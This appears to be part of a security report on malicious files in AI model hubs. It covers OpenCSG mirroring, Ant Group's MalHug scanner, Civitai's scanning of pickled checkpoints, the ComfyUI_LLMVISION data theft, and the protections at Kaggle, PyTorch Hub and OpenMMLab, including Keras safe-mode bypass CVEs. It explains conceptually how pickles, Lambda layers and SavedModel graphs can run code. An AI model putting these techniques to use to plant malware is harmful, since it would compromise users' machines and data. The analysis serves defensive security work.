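Identity registration is more relevant to malware than content review is, because an attacker who has to give a real name must risk being traced or use a stolen identity. Registration does not make an upload safe, since someone can take over a genuine account. The Qwen2 attacker obtained accounts on ModelScope, so whatever registration ModelScope required did not keep that attacker out.

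### How OpenCSG copies models

Some models on the Chinese hubs are copies of models first published elsewhere. For example, Siddiq and colleagues cite a ModelScope page that hosts Microsoft's language model Phi-3-mini under an account called LLM-Research. People can make these copies by hand, but CSGHub's synchronisation feature makes them in bulk.

OpenCSG's *Using Multi-Source Synchronization* explains how synchronization works for a company with its own CSGHub installation. Ordinary users can see descriptions and file lists for models on OpenCSG's public site. When an administrator chooses a model and clicks "Synchronize", CSGHub downloads the files. It blocks deployment and further training until the download finishes, because a half-copied model could cause errors.

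According to OpenCSG's undated page *Multi-Source Synchronization*, the free edition can copy only from OpenCSG's public site, while the enterprise edition can add other sources, such as a company's private cloud. According to *CSGHub Release Notes v2026.07*, OpenCSG rebuilt the synchronisation system in July 2026, adding a username and access token and better handling of failed transfers.

Siddiq and colleagues use this feature to explain the uneven monthly counts of new repositories with custom code on OpenCSG: 1,013 in June 2024, 4 in July, 3,863 in August and 3 in September. August accounts for about 63% of the 6,165 custom-code repositories in their OpenCSG sample. They attribute the jump to version 0.7.0 of CSGHub, which they say let OpenCSG import thousands of outside repositories automatically. They also mention a new integration for AI agents, and they link the quiet months to OpenCSG's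 infrastructure changes.

OpenCSG's own description of version 0.7 does not fit this explanation well. *ReleaseNote v0.7* describes the new feature as letting a private installation preview and copy models from the public OpenCSG site. OpenCSG's *CSGHub Summary*, in a copy from June 2025, describes the mirroring component the same way. Copying in that direction would add repositories to companies' private hubs, not to OpenCSG's public one. OpenCSG's roadmap for CSGHub did list Hugging Face as a source, but that doesn't show that the company ever enabled such a connection.

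A bulk import is still the most likely cause of the August figure. Thousands of independent users are unlikely to have uploaded custom code in one month and almost none in the months before and after. The whole hub also grew very quickly. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 26,187 models on OpenCSG on 6 July 2024, and Siddiq and colleagues counted 192,556 about fifteen months later. But it is unclear where the August repositories came from or whether OpenCSG used the version 0.7 feature to import them.

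### What a copy leaves behind

A mirror copies a repository's files, but much of what protects a visitor to Hugging Face is not in those files. Scan results, for example, appear in the hub's web interface, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A mirror would have to request this information separately and add a place to display it.

| Item | Where it is kept | What happens when CSGHub copies the model |
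|---|---|---|
| Weights, settings and Python files | In the repository | The copy includes them, even if they are malicious |
| A warning the uploader wrote in the model card | In the repository | The copy includes it, as it stood at the last synchronisation |
| Scan labels and the hub's own warnings | On the original hub's website | OpenCSG's synchronisation guides do not mention them |
| A later fix | In the original repository | The copy gets it only when an administrator synchronises again |
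| A removal | On the original hub | Unclear |

CSGHub marks a finished copy as downloaded and verified. "Verified" means the copy passed an integrity check, which guards against incomplete files. The check doesn't test whether a file is safe, so an exact copy of a malicious pickle would pass.

Fixes can arrive late because, when the original changes, CSGHub marks the model as waiting for synchronisation and leaves the old copy available until an administrator acts. The delay helps reliability, since a sudden change could break software that depends on the model, and it lets the administrator inspect the differences first. But a company can also go on using a malicious version after the publisher has replaced it. CSGHub keeps a record of each version it has copied, so an administrator can return to the malicious one by accident.

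Removals are the most worrying case. OpenCSG's guide lists statuses for a new version of the original, a download in progress, a successful download and a failed one, but none for a model that the original hub has withdrawn for containing malware. CSGHub might report a failed synchronisation or leave the old copy in place. A failure message alone would give an administrator no particular reason to suspect malware.

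These delays add up when a model is copied more than once. If OpenCSG copied a model from Hugging Face and a company then copied it from OpenCSG, a removal by Hugging Face would protect the company's staff only after both OpenCSG and the company had removed their copies. It is unknown how often this happens or whether mirrors increase the overall risk.

One safeguard does survive copying. The `trust_remote_code` setting belongs to the user's loading library, so it applies to a copy as well.

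### MalHug: a company checks its own mirror

A company that keeps its own mirror can also scan it, whatever the original hub does. Ant Group, a large Chinese financial technology company, did this in 2024 with a detection system called MalHug, which ran for more than three months on its internal copy of Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Ant Group's online bank, MYbank, built the system, and MYbank helped fund the research.

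MalHug looks for attacks in dataset loading scripts and in model files that can carry code. Some datasets included a loading script, a Python file that Hugging Face's library at the time ran by default when a user loaded the dataset. The model files that can carry code are pickles and Keras models with a Lambda layer. For a pickle, MalHug unpacks the archive and translates the loading instructions into readable form without running them. If any of them could call a function, it reconstructs the Python code and extracts the suspicious part.

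MalHug then uses taint analysis, which follows data through a program from where it enters to where it ends up. Reading the computer's settings or sending a web request may be harmless, but code that reads the settings and sends them to an outside server looks like theft. MalHug also searches for known patterns of malicious commands and disguised code, which the names of Python functions would not reveal. Researchers reviewed the results by hand.

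MalHug avoids many false alarms that a simple list of dangerous functions would raise. Its first filter found 4,639 uses of risky functions, and 91.2% of them were Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels `getattr` unsafe because an attacker can use it to reach dangerous functions. Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of `getattr` among these cases, so a scanner that treated every use as an attack would have produced more than 4,000 false alarms.

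The mirror held 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, 179.4 terabytes in all, although 133,058 of the model repositories were empty and only 6,578 of the datasets had loading scripts. MalHug found 91 malicious models, or about one in every 7,800. Of these, 76 were in pickle or closely related formats and 15 were Keras models. It also found 9 malicious dataset scripts.

These are the same 91 models that Digregorio and colleagues cite as evidence about Hugging Face. Some were proofs of concept that did no direct harm, but others look more serious. One account uploaded ten models, labelled as research, that opened reverse shells to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. One of the dataset scripts stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

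The number of attacks MalHug missed is harder to estimate, because Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of known malicious models to test it on and compared it with other tools by features instead of detection rates. They also had to exclude about 55,000 models with restricted access. They describe how MalHug found the files but not whether Ant Group then blocked its staff from using them.

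Few organisations could copy the full arrangement, because the mirror server alone had 256 terabytes of storage. A smaller company could apply the same checks to the few models it uses, which would need far less equipment. It would also have to check the Python files that define a custom model, because MalHug did not examine them and the fake Qwen2 models took that route.

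## Civitai: from pickled image checkpoints to safetensors

Ant Group could scan its own copy of a hub before its staff used the models. A typical Civitai visitor is a hobbyist who downloads an image model to a home computer and has only the hub's labels and an antivirus program to judge whether it is safe. Civitai's shift towards safetensors has removed much of the risk from weights files. But image tools also depend on add-ons written in ordinary Python, and a safer weights format doesn't make those add-ons any safer.

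### Stable Diffusion and the .ckpt file

Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images, became public in August 2022. It could run on a home graphics card, so people could use it for free and train their own versions. They usually shared these as .ckpt (checkpoint) files, which are PyTorch pickles and can run code when loaded.

*A guide on safetensors and how to convert .ckpt models to .safetensors*, written for hobbyists, explains that researchers had meant the .ckpt format for use inside their own labs, where people generally know who made a file. The guide describes a .ckpt as more or less a ZIP file with Python code inside, though it actually holds pickle instructions that can call Python functions. In the guide's realistic example of an attack, someone unzips a popular model, adds a malicious line, zips it up again and shares the altered model, which could still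 make the same pictures.

Civitai grew out of this exchange of files between strangers. Its founder Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, had made a model of each member of his family. In an interview republished by AIPressRoom, he recalled that people were sharing models on Reddit and Discord, and he wanted a place where they were easier to browse. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates Civitai's code repository to 11 October 2022, and the site launched in November. Goldman reports in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* that it grew from a four-person start-up with fewer than 100,000 users to a company of 15 with 10 million unique visitors a month.

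A home user's protection depended partly on the program that opened the file. According to an article on Towards AI, AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, a popular way to run Stable Diffusion, had a built-in safety check for pickles, while DiffusionBee, an image program for the Mac, had none. The writer found a separate scanner with a graphical interface, but its developer had released it only as a Windows program. A Mac user who did not want to type commands therefore depended more on the hub to check the file.

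### What Civitai checks

Civitai was scanning files by 17 February 2023, the scan date in its record for a checkpoint called ChilloutMix, and may have started earlier. The record included results from a virus scan and a pickle scan, the same two types that Civitai still reported in 2026.

Civitai's guide for programmers, in a copy from January 2026, lists four possible values for each scan result: Pending, Success, Danger and Error. These values distinguish a pending scan from a failed one, which Hugging Face's badges do not. Civitai also reports when it scanned the file and whether the format is SafeTensor, PickleTensor or Other.

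Civitai's *ModelClamScan*, in a copy from August 2026, describes a service that runs ClamAV on a model file. The virus result presumably comes from this service. ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so the pickle scan, which checks what a file would import, matters more for a .ckpt.

"Success" on the pickle scan means different things for different file formats, so a careful user should read the result together with the format. ChilloutMix has that result, with the message "No Pickle imports", but it is a safetensors file and should contain no pickle at all. For a .ckpt file, "Success" means that the scanner read the imports and found none that it flags as dangerous.

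Civitai's documentation does not name the pickle scanner or list the imports the scanner treats as dangerous, so it is unclear whether the flaws that let malicious files past PickleScan on Hugging Face also affected Civitai. The documentation also does not specify whether a "Danger" result stops the download or only warns the user.

Many people download from Civitai through other programs, which can request a file's scan results first. Civitai's *Model versions* (August 2026) still includes both results for each file. Civitai's *Models* (November 2026) covers lists of models, and its example includes each file's format and fingerprints but no scan results. Civitai may have shortened the example. If not, a program that works from the list must make a second request to find out whether a file passed.

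The fingerprints help identify copies that have lost their labels. Someone who got a model from a friend or another hub can calculate the file's fingerprint and send it to Civitai. If Civitai has published exactly that file, it returns the model's record, including the scan results. It returns the same error for an unknown file as for one from a version that is no longer published, so the user can't tell which it is.

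Civitai also uses fingerprints or something like them to find copies. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the site's changelog, records in October 2026 that Civitai now refuses a model file already live on another creator's page and unpublishes copies it finds when scanning a file. This seems meant to protect creators, and the notes do not mention malware. But the same method would work on exact copies of a known malicious file, which Hugging Face failed to block in the fake Qwen2 campaign.

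### Whether Civitai still serves pickles

Civitai probably still served some pickled files in 2026. It still listed PickleTensor as a format in January and was reporting pickle scans in August. Its changelog for September to November does not appear to mention a ban. It is less certain that Civitai accepts new pickled files, because a hub can keep old files available after it stops taking new ones.

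Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists Civitai among the projects that use the format. Users with a Civitai account can set a preferred format, which the site uses to choose the main file for each model. The checkpoint in Civitai's 2026 examples, WAI-illustrious-SDXL, is a safetensors file, and the model had about 1.27 million downloads across its versions. This is only one model, and Civitai does not publish the share of its files or downloads that are still pickles.

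Civitai is stricter about what runs on its own machines. In September 2026, it began letting paying members load any checkpoint into its online image generator if the file was in safetensors format and belonged to a model family the generator already supported. According to Releasebot, its training service also has a safetensors rule, which Civitai moved onto its servers that month. Civitai doesn't give its reasons, but a malicious pickle in the generator could run code on the company's computers, whereas the risk from a downloaded old .ckpt falls on the user.

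A hub can apply the same strictness to downloads. As of October 2026, Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for image models, does not offer pickle weights files for normal download, according to its *trust* page. It checks any pickle with ClamAV and a restricted PyTorch loader, but withholds even the files that pass. This would be harder for Civitai because it would cut off older models whose creators never made a safetensors version, unless Civitai converted them itself.

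### The Sirefef alarms

By January 2023, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, was reporting a trojan called Sirefef in Stable Diffusion checkpoints. Sirefef, also known as ZeroAccess, is a family of Windows malware whose network Microsoft and police agencies disrupted in 2013. Several people posted about the alerts on Hugging Face's discussion pages, and one of them had first downloaded the file from Civitai.

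That user, GoddessFreya13, wrote in *Converting the ckpt files into safetensor is a good idea* that Defender had found the trojan in version 1.1 of a model. Hoping for a clean copy, GoddessFreya13 downloaded the model again from Hugging Face and got the same alarm. The second alarm makes it less likely that someone had tampered with only the Civitai copy. It doesn't show whether the original was infected, because an exact copy would trigger the same alarm whether or not the original was infected.

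In another thread, *Report*, YoungMasterFromSect described Sirefef alarms for two items inside RD1412.ckpt. Someone replied that a checkpoint is "basically just data" and never runs as a program. This was a poor reason to dismiss the alarm, since a .ckpt is a pickle and loading it can run code.

The location of the flagged items was a better reason to suspect a false alarm. YoungMasterFromSect wrote that both were in the "data folder". In the ZIP archive that PyTorch produces, the pickle instructions are in a file called data.pkl, while a separate folder called data holds the model's weights as raw numbers. If Defender flagged that folder, its Sirefef signature had matched data in the weights, and it had found nothing wrong with the instructions.

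An antivirus rule can match a file this large by chance if the rule is loose enough. A particular four-byte pattern should turn up about once in four gigabytes of random bytes, while an eight-byte pattern should turn up in only about one in four billion such files. Weights are not random bytes, and the exact Sirefef rule isn't public, so this arithmetic cannot show what happened, but it does show that a false alarm would need a short pattern or a rule that was loose in some other way. The detection's full name, Trojan:Win32/Sirefef!cfg, suggests that the rule targeted the malware's configuration data, which may be harder to recognise reliably than a program.

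Defender has also flagged models from publishers with little motive to spread malware. In *Windows flags trojan in google/flan-t5-small*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes Defender quarantining part of a small Google language model as a different trojan, Wacatac. This report makes false alarms on model files more plausible, but it is no evidence of whether a particular .ckpt from an unknown uploader is safe.

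In January 2023, yonosoy told the publisher aipicasso in *Report* that Defender had found Sirefef in its model. yonosoy thought the alarm might be false, since the same thing had happened with other models, but a pickle scanner had also returned an error. An error means the scanner did not finish, so it neither confirms nor rules out malware. The publisher had converted the model to safetensors by 5 January.

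A user then tried the new version and still got "Error verifying pickled file", along with an error about an unexpected byte. This could also have a harmless cause. A safetensors file starts with its header length, which can begin with almost any byte. A program that mistook the file for a pickle would try to read that byte as an instruction and fail. The publisher promised to look into the problem on Windows 11, but the outcome is not in the thread.

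To settle any of these cases, someone would have had to list the pickle's imports, work out what its instructions did and publish the file's fingerprint so that others could check. None of the threads includes such an analysis. Most of the cases were probably false alarms, given the location of the RD1412 detections and the alarms on other models. But an attacker can store malicious data in the data folder and have the pickle fetch it, so even the RD1412 case is unresolved.

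### How conversion changed the question

GoddessFreya13 scanned every downloaded model and had never seen an alarm on a safetensors file. This fits both explanations, because converting a model to safetensors would remove a malicious pickle but could also stop a false match. Defender can inspect the many items in a ZIP archive one by one, while safetensors stores the same numbers in one continuous file with a different beginning.

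The converted file has no pickle instructions to run, so it no longer matters much to the person downloading it which explanation was right. After an alarm on another model, halr9000 wrote in *Report*, "I'm sure it's a false positive, but it's annoying and preventable with safetensors." Uploaders therefore had a reason to convert even files they were certain were clean.

Converting a suspicious .ckpt file to safetensors can itself infect the user's computer, because the conversion may require opening the file. *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI*, the page for a free conversion program, warns that the tool loads the .ckpt first and may therefore run a malicious pickle. It advises people to convert only models they trust or to use an online service.

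Newer software has reduced this danger. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that the restricted weights-only setting would become the default from version 2.6. Before that, PyTorch used Python's full pickle loader unless the programmer chose otherwise. Image programs remain exposed if they use an older PyTorch or switch the setting off to keep old models working.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the early safetensors loader did not properly compare the header with the amount of data after it. An attacker could therefore add data to the end of a file without making it invalid. The same file could then also be a valid ZIP or Keras file, and two programs could read it as two different models. This would not make the safetensors loader run code, but it could matter if another program opened the file in another format. The loader now rejects such files.

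### Suspected, demonstrated and confirmed cases

GoddessFreya13's Sirefef report describes a suspected case on Civitai. The other Sirefef reports describe suspected cases on Hugging Face, and none shows that the same files were on Civitai.

Hugging Face's example pickle shows that a .ckpt can carry an attack, and real attackers have used the same mechanism. The security company Rapid7 found pickled model files containing VShell, a tool for remotely running commands and transferring files on a victim's computer. PyTorch cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who attacked model training on a large computer cluster, partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints. Neither case is known to involve Civitai.

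The available evidence contains no confirmed case of a malicious checkpoint on Civitai that is backed by a primary source. TechTactician's *Ckpt vs. Safetensors In Stable Diffusion (Differences & Safety)* mentions "some recorded instances" of malicious code in Stable Diffusion .ckpt files and adds that there had been no major incidents. This is too general to establish a case on a particular hub.

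This gap is weak evidence that Civitai was clean. MalHug ran on a copy of Hugging Face, and Siddiq and colleagues left Civitai out of their comparison, so neither project could have found an attack there. Home users are also less likely than companies to save an infected file and have someone analyse it. Civitai's scanners may have caught malicious uploads, but Civitai has not published totals, so outsiders cannot tell.

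### Extensions for image tools

Safetensors makes only the weights safe to load. People who make images at home often install extensions too, for example to add a new way of controlling a pose or to connect the image program to a language model. These extensions are programs, so the user has to trust whoever wrote them.

ComfyUI, a popular image program, depends heavily on them. Its users connect boxes called nodes, each of which does one job, such as loading a model or enlarging a picture. Anyone can write new nodes in Python. People also share workflows, text files that list the nodes and their connections. A workflow does not include its nodes' Python code, so users have to install any nodes they lack before it will run. ComfyUI then loads that code each time it starts, and the code has the same access to the computer as the user.

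In June 2024, a Reddit user warned that a node called ComfyUI_LLMVISION was stealing data. Its author had published it on GitHub as a way to use language models from OpenAI and Anthropic within ComfyUI. The node came with a list of other software to install, which is normal for Python, but the list pointed to altered copies of the two companies' Python libraries that contained the malicious code. The code collected browser passwords, card details and browsing history and sent them to a Discord channel. The Reddit user had started receiving notices of suspicious logins about a week after installing the node.

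A group calling itself NullBulge claimed responsibility. In May 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a California man who had posed as NullBulge had agreed to plead guilty to hacking a Disney employee. He got into the employee's computer with a fake AI-art program he had posted on GitHub and other sites. The evidence of harm in this case is far stronger than in any of the Sirefef threads.

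ComfyUI_LLMVISION came from GitHub and contained no weights, so even a perfect scan of every checkpoint on Civitai would not have stopped it. The malicious code was in the libraries the node installed, so someone reading only the node's own code could also have missed the theft. Running ComfyUI in an isolated environment, without access to the user's browser or personal files, would have protected the stored passwords even with the node installed.

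## Kaggle, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab: relying on a sandbox, a prompt or a reviewer

Kaggle isolates models this way by default when users run them in its online notebooks. PyTorch Hub has no such environment and instead asks users whether they trust a repository before its code runs. At OpenMMLab, maintainers read each contribution before publishing it. The three hubs rely on these measures in place of a scanner, since none had documented one by autumn 2025. Digregorio and colleagues read Kaggle's pages that August, and Siddiq and colleagues covered PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab as of October.

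| Hub | How a model gets in | Main protection for the user | Malware scanning by the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Models | Any user can upload | Cloud notebooks, separate from the user's computer | None documented (August 2025) |
| TensorFlow Hub | Through Kaggle since 2023 | Same as Kaggle | None documented (August 2025) |
| Keras Hub | The Keras project's own collection; users' uploads go to Kaggle or Hugging Face | Checks in the Keras loading software | None documented (August 2025) |
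| PyTorch Hub | Anyone with a public GitHub repository can offer one | A question before the code runs | None documented (October 2025) |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers accept a proposed change | Human review before publication | None documented (October 2025) |

### Kaggle's notebooks

In January 2024 Kaggle let its whole community publish models. According to Constellation Research's *Kaggle launches Kaggle Models*, users can upload models built in any framework, with up to 100 gigabytes per variation, and must document the framework, weights and licence. Owners can keep a model private or make it public. Google's *Publish your Keras models on Kaggle and Hugging Face* mentions that Kaggle also gives each model a usability rating, which shows the owner which details are missing. The rating measures how complete the description is, so a well-documented trojan could score highly.

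A Kaggle notebook is a web page where a user writes Python in short blocks, runs them on Kaggle's machines and sees the results underneath. Kaggle's *docker python*, the public repository for the notebook software, shows that each notebook starts from a Docker image, a ready-made package of system files and Python libraries that runs as a container. If a model opens a reverse shell there, the attacker gets access to the container but not to the browser passwords and personal files on the user's laptop.

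In its repository, Kaggle presents notebooks as a convenience that spares people from downloading data or setting up software. Digregorio and colleagues concluded that Kaggle's security rests mainly on the isolation of these notebooks. They found no explicit security measures for models in Kaggle's documentation, so it is unclear what Kaggle itself expects the isolation to withstand.

The isolation protects the user's computer, but not necessarily the user's data. According to a book chapter on Kaggle notebooks from the technical publisher Packt, a notebook can have internet access, stored secrets (such as passwords and access keys) and connections to Google's cloud storage and databases. Malicious code in a model could use whatever the notebook can use. With internet access and a key to a company's cloud storage, it could copy the company's files to an outside server. A notebook with no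 internet access and no secrets is a much safer place to open a stranger's model.

Containers can also fail, as one did when the fake Qwen2 variant broke out of it. Kaggle may also use stronger means to separate its users, but its software repository doesn't show whether it does.

### What remains after a download

Kaggle isolates a model only while it runs in a Kaggle notebook. Keras can load a Kaggle model from its `kaggle://` address with one line of Python, and the same line works on a laptop. There, the model's code can access the same files and passwords as the user. The only remaining protection comes from the file's format, the loading library's settings and any isolation the user sets up.

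Kaggle's sandbox doesn't protect people who download a model and run it elsewhere, which would matter less if Kaggle also scanned uploads. It doesn't appear to have announced any model scanning since August 2025, though it may scan without announcing it. Google has tried out cryptographic signing with Kaggle, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, but signing doesn't replace scanning.

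TensorFlow Hub's models are in the same position. The hub, built for Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, once had people review submissions. Under an older Chinese version of TensorFlow's instructions, publishers had to export the model, write its documentation and send a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) for review. After the move to Kaggle in 2023, under TensorFlow's *Publishing Process*, they had to email Kaggle a username, a short name for their organisation and the address of a square profile picture. Kaggle later opened uploads to everyone, and publishers no longer needed early access. It is unclear whether the old reviewers looked for malicious behaviour or only for missing documentation, so it is hard to judge how much the change weakened security.

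Keras Hub is a collection of ready-made models for Keras, a simplified interface for building neural networks that works closely with TensorFlow. Its upload function can send a user's model to either Kaggle or Hugging Face. In Keras' guide to uploading, a small language model reaches Kaggle as eight files: five JSON files, two files of weights and a vocabulary list. On Hugging Face, the same files would pass through several scanners. Publishers therefore decide whether a model goes through any documented scanning when they choose where to upload it, probably without thinking about security.

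### SavedModel can run code by design

Digregorio and colleagues name standard formats as Kaggle's other protection, but Kaggle accepts models from any framework, so publishers don't have to use a safe format. A standard format can also be unsafe. "Standard" means that common software can open the file, which is true of pickle too.

SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, is a good example. It is a folder that holds the weights, some optional files and a computation graph, which lists the model's operations and how the result of one feeds into the next. Most operations are arithmetic, but some read and write files. Digregorio and colleagues cite an attack called TensorAbuse, which doesn't need pickle or a bug in TensorFlow. In it, Zhu and colleagues used legitimate TensorFlow operations to access files and send network messages while the model was running.

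TensorFlow's security policy treats models as programs and using an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. Anyone who loads a SavedModel from a stranger should assume that it can execute arbitrary code. TensorFlow therefore does not count harm from an untrusted model as a vulnerability, so users cannot expect a future update to make such models safe.

A TensorFlow checkpoint, which holds stored values without the graph, is less dangerous but not harmless. TensorFlow gives the example of a program that builds a file path from text stored in the checkpoint. An attacker who changes the text could make the program read or overwrite a different file.

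TensorFlow's advice is to run untrusted models in a sandbox, because there are "no good ways to detect malicious models". This supports Kaggle's approach, since for a SavedModel, an isolated notebook may well protect the user better than a scanner would. It also makes downloading the model more worrying, because the download removes the one protection that the format's own developers recommend.

Some standard formats are safer because they restrict what a model can do. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations, although outside libraries can add more. The developers of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, call ONNX the most secure way to store scikit-learn models. But many of these models don't convert to ONNX, and those that do are suitable for making predictions but not for further training.

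### Keras's safe mode

Keras is designed to keep more of that flexibility. A .keras file is a ZIP archive with the weights and a JSON description of the model's layers, from which Keras rebuilds the whole model. The obvious danger is the Python code that a Lambda layer can contain. Since version 2.13, Keras has had a safe mode, on by default, that blocks loading such code from a .keras file.

Before 2025, nobody had registered a vulnerability in Keras's safe mode or the .keras format. Digregorio and colleagues then found three ways around safe mode by reading the Keras source code. Each has a CVE number in the official record of known flaws.

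CVE-2025-1550, described earlier, let a file name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer. Safe mode did not stop the attack because it checked for Lambda layers, and the attack did not need one. Keras checked only that the name referred to a function. The attacker could choose a function that runs system commands and supply the command through the connections that normally carry data between layers. After the fix in version 3.9, most of the modules that Keras still trusted were its own.

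The attack behind CVE-2025-9906 used those trusted modules. Besides carrying code, a Lambda layer can refer to an existing function, and Keras contains a function that turns safe mode off. A malicious file could call that function during loading and then load harmful code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) lists version 3.11.0 as the first fixed release. The fix lets a file import only the types of object Keras is meant to save, and it blocks several internal functions by name. A related flaw, CVE-2025-8747, which JFrog researcher Andrey Polkovnichenko found independently, let a file use Keras's internal functions to download other files.

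CVE-2025-9905 took much less ingenuity to exploit. Keras still opens an older format, HDF5, whose files usually end in .h5. When a user loaded one with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without warning, so an attacker could put ordinary malicious code in a Lambda layer. OSV's *CVE-2025-9905* lists every version from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.11.3 as affected.

Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 problem to Google's open-source security team, which marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that developers commit to defending, so any bypass counts as a flaw. Google's team had changed its view after the earlier bypass and doubted that a truly safe mode was possible in Python. The team said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who accepted the report and extended safe mode to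 HDF5 files.

Later vulnerabilities support Google's caution. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025) describes a flaw in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, which already had the fix for CVE-2025-9906. A layer that wraps a PyTorch model let a file run code with safe mode on. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), published in April 2026, describes another flaw, in a layer that loads a SavedModel. In Keras 3.13.0, a .keras file could load an attacker's SavedModel, the other standard format on Kaggle, despite safe mode, and the attacker's code would run when the victim used the model.

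GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists eleven separate Keras advisories for 2026 up to November, not counting a withdrawn duplicate. Three describe running arbitrary code. Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) recorded one of these in July. If a program rebuilt a Lambda layer outside the usual loading function, safe mode was not set, and Keras treated it as switched off. Most of the other advisories concern files that could read from or write to the wrong place on the user's disk. Two describe modestly sized models that declare enormous arrays, so the computer runs out of memory when opening them.

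Researchers only started looking closely at Keras in 2025, so its clean record before then probably reflected little scrutiny, and the increase in advisories does not necessarily mean it became less safe. Some of the flaws also affect only programs that use Keras in unusual ways. Safe mode is still worth leaving on because it blocks the simplest attack, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a stranger's file is harmless.

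The name "safe mode" seems to lead users to expect more protection than Google describes. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, respondents rated their comfort with loading a Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. Of the 53 respondents, 44 worried about arbitrary code with it off and 8 with it on, and half of those eight were cybersecurity specialists. People who only see `safe_mode=True` in an example wouldn't know that Keras' *Whole model saving & loading*, in a copy from September 2026, describes the setting more narrowly, as a way to disallow "unsafe lambda deserialization".

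Fixes also reach home users slowly. After Keras 3.9 came out, Digregorio and colleagues found that versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer releases, though download counts are an imperfect measure because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same old version. Kaggle maintains the software image for its notebooks, so it can update Keras for everyone who uses the standard image. Someone who moves the model to a laptop has to install the update themselves.

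### PyTorch Hub: a question before the code runs

To offer a model through PyTorch Hub, a publisher adds a Python script called hubconf.py to a GitHub repository. The script contains functions for fetching and building the model. When a user calls `torch.hub.load` with the name of the repository, PyTorch downloads the repository and runs the script on the user's machine.

The script is ordinary Python, so the safety of the weights file matters less here than on most hubs. PyTorch's weights-only setting limits what a pickle can do but has no effect on code in hubconf.py. Every PyTorch Hub model is therefore a custom-code model, including those from the most reputable publishers.

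PyTorch's protection is a setting called `trust_repo`, which can prompt users to confirm that they trust a repository before loading a model from it. The prompt can prevent some mistakes. For example, someone who meant to load a model from a well-known laboratory might notice an unfamiliar account name and stop. PyTorch's documentation also warns that models are programs.

The prompt does not help the user judge the code. To do that, the user would have to open the repository and read the script and everything it imports, and few people will do that for a model they have already decided to try. Programmers can also skip the prompt by setting `trust_repo` to true, and those who copy an example that does so may never see it. A repository can also change after someone has decided to trust it.

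We don't know how often the prompt changes anyone's mind. Siddiq and colleagues collected 23 discussions from PyTorch Hub's forums for their study of developers' concerns, but none were relevant. The closest evidence is from Hugging Face, where many developers misunderstood what the equivalent setting allowed. PyTorch's users are probably not much better informed.

PyTorch Hub also has an official list of models, which publishers join by sending a pull request to the PyTorch team. Siddiq and colleagues counted 26 repositories linked from the list, most of them for images, speech or other audio. None dated from between October 2022 and September 2025.

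The same command can load a model from any public GitHub repository that has a suitable script, even if the repository is not on the list and the PyTorch team has never seen it. "Available through PyTorch Hub" can therefore describe a model from the official list or one that a stranger put on GitHub that morning. This ambiguity also explains why Siddiq and colleagues describe a hub where anyone can freely publish but count only 26 repositories. Anyone can publish a repository that the command will load, but the count includes only those on the list.

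A careful user can check whether a repository is on the list before loading it. That is better than relying on the prompt alone, because someone on the PyTorch team has at least agreed to include the model. But it is unclear how closely the team examines the code, or whether it reviews changes the owner later makes on GitHub.

### OpenMMLab: a reviewer before publication

OpenMMLab leaves the decision to a maintainer instead of the user. A contributor proposes a model as a pull request, which a maintainer has to accept before the model joins the collection. Siddiq and colleagues call this "verify-first", and OpenMMLab was the only one of the five hubs they studied that worked this way. Users then load the models, mostly for object detection and other vision tasks, through OpenMMLab's own library.

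A competent reviewer would probably have stopped most of the attacks on Hugging Face in 2026. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository contained no model, and the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site. A scanner checks such code against known patterns, but a reviewer can ask why a language model would need a text-sharing site and reject the contribution if the answer is unconvincing. Review also makes it harder for attackers to use quick, disposable accounts, which both campaigns depended on.

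Weights are harder to review than code, and reviewers need a tool to list the imports in a pickled checkpoint. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanner at OpenMMLab, and they do not report whether its maintainers inspect weights files or only the code. A reviewer could also approve a script that looks harmless but installs a compromised library, the method used in the ComfyUI_LLMVISION theft. Maintainers reviewing research code probably care most about whether the model gives the right results. Siddiq and colleagues' analysis tools flagged weaknesses, mostly minor, in 12 of the 16 OpenMMLab repositories.

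OpenMMLab displays no alerts about running custom code, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to its collection being reviewed. That is reasonable as long as the review works. But if a malicious contribution got through, or an attacker took over a maintainer's account, there would be no documented scanner to detect the code and no prompt to warn users before they ran it.

The greatest limitation is coverage. OpenMMLab had 16 repositories and, like the PyTorch list, none created in the three years to September 2025. Someone looking for a recent language model has to go to a hub with open uploads, where OpenMMLab's reviewers don't check the models.

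Siddiq and colleagues consider manual review impractical on Hugging Face, which receives thousands of new models a day. This is surely right for the whole site, but less obviously so for repositories with custom code, where human review would add most. The busiest month in their data was April 2025, when Hugging Face gained 4,898 of these repositories, or about 163 a day. If each took half an hour to review, that month's additions would take about 2,450 hours, or roughly 15 full-time reviewers. Many of those repositories adapt the same few releases, so reviewers could save time by approving each distinct Python file once.

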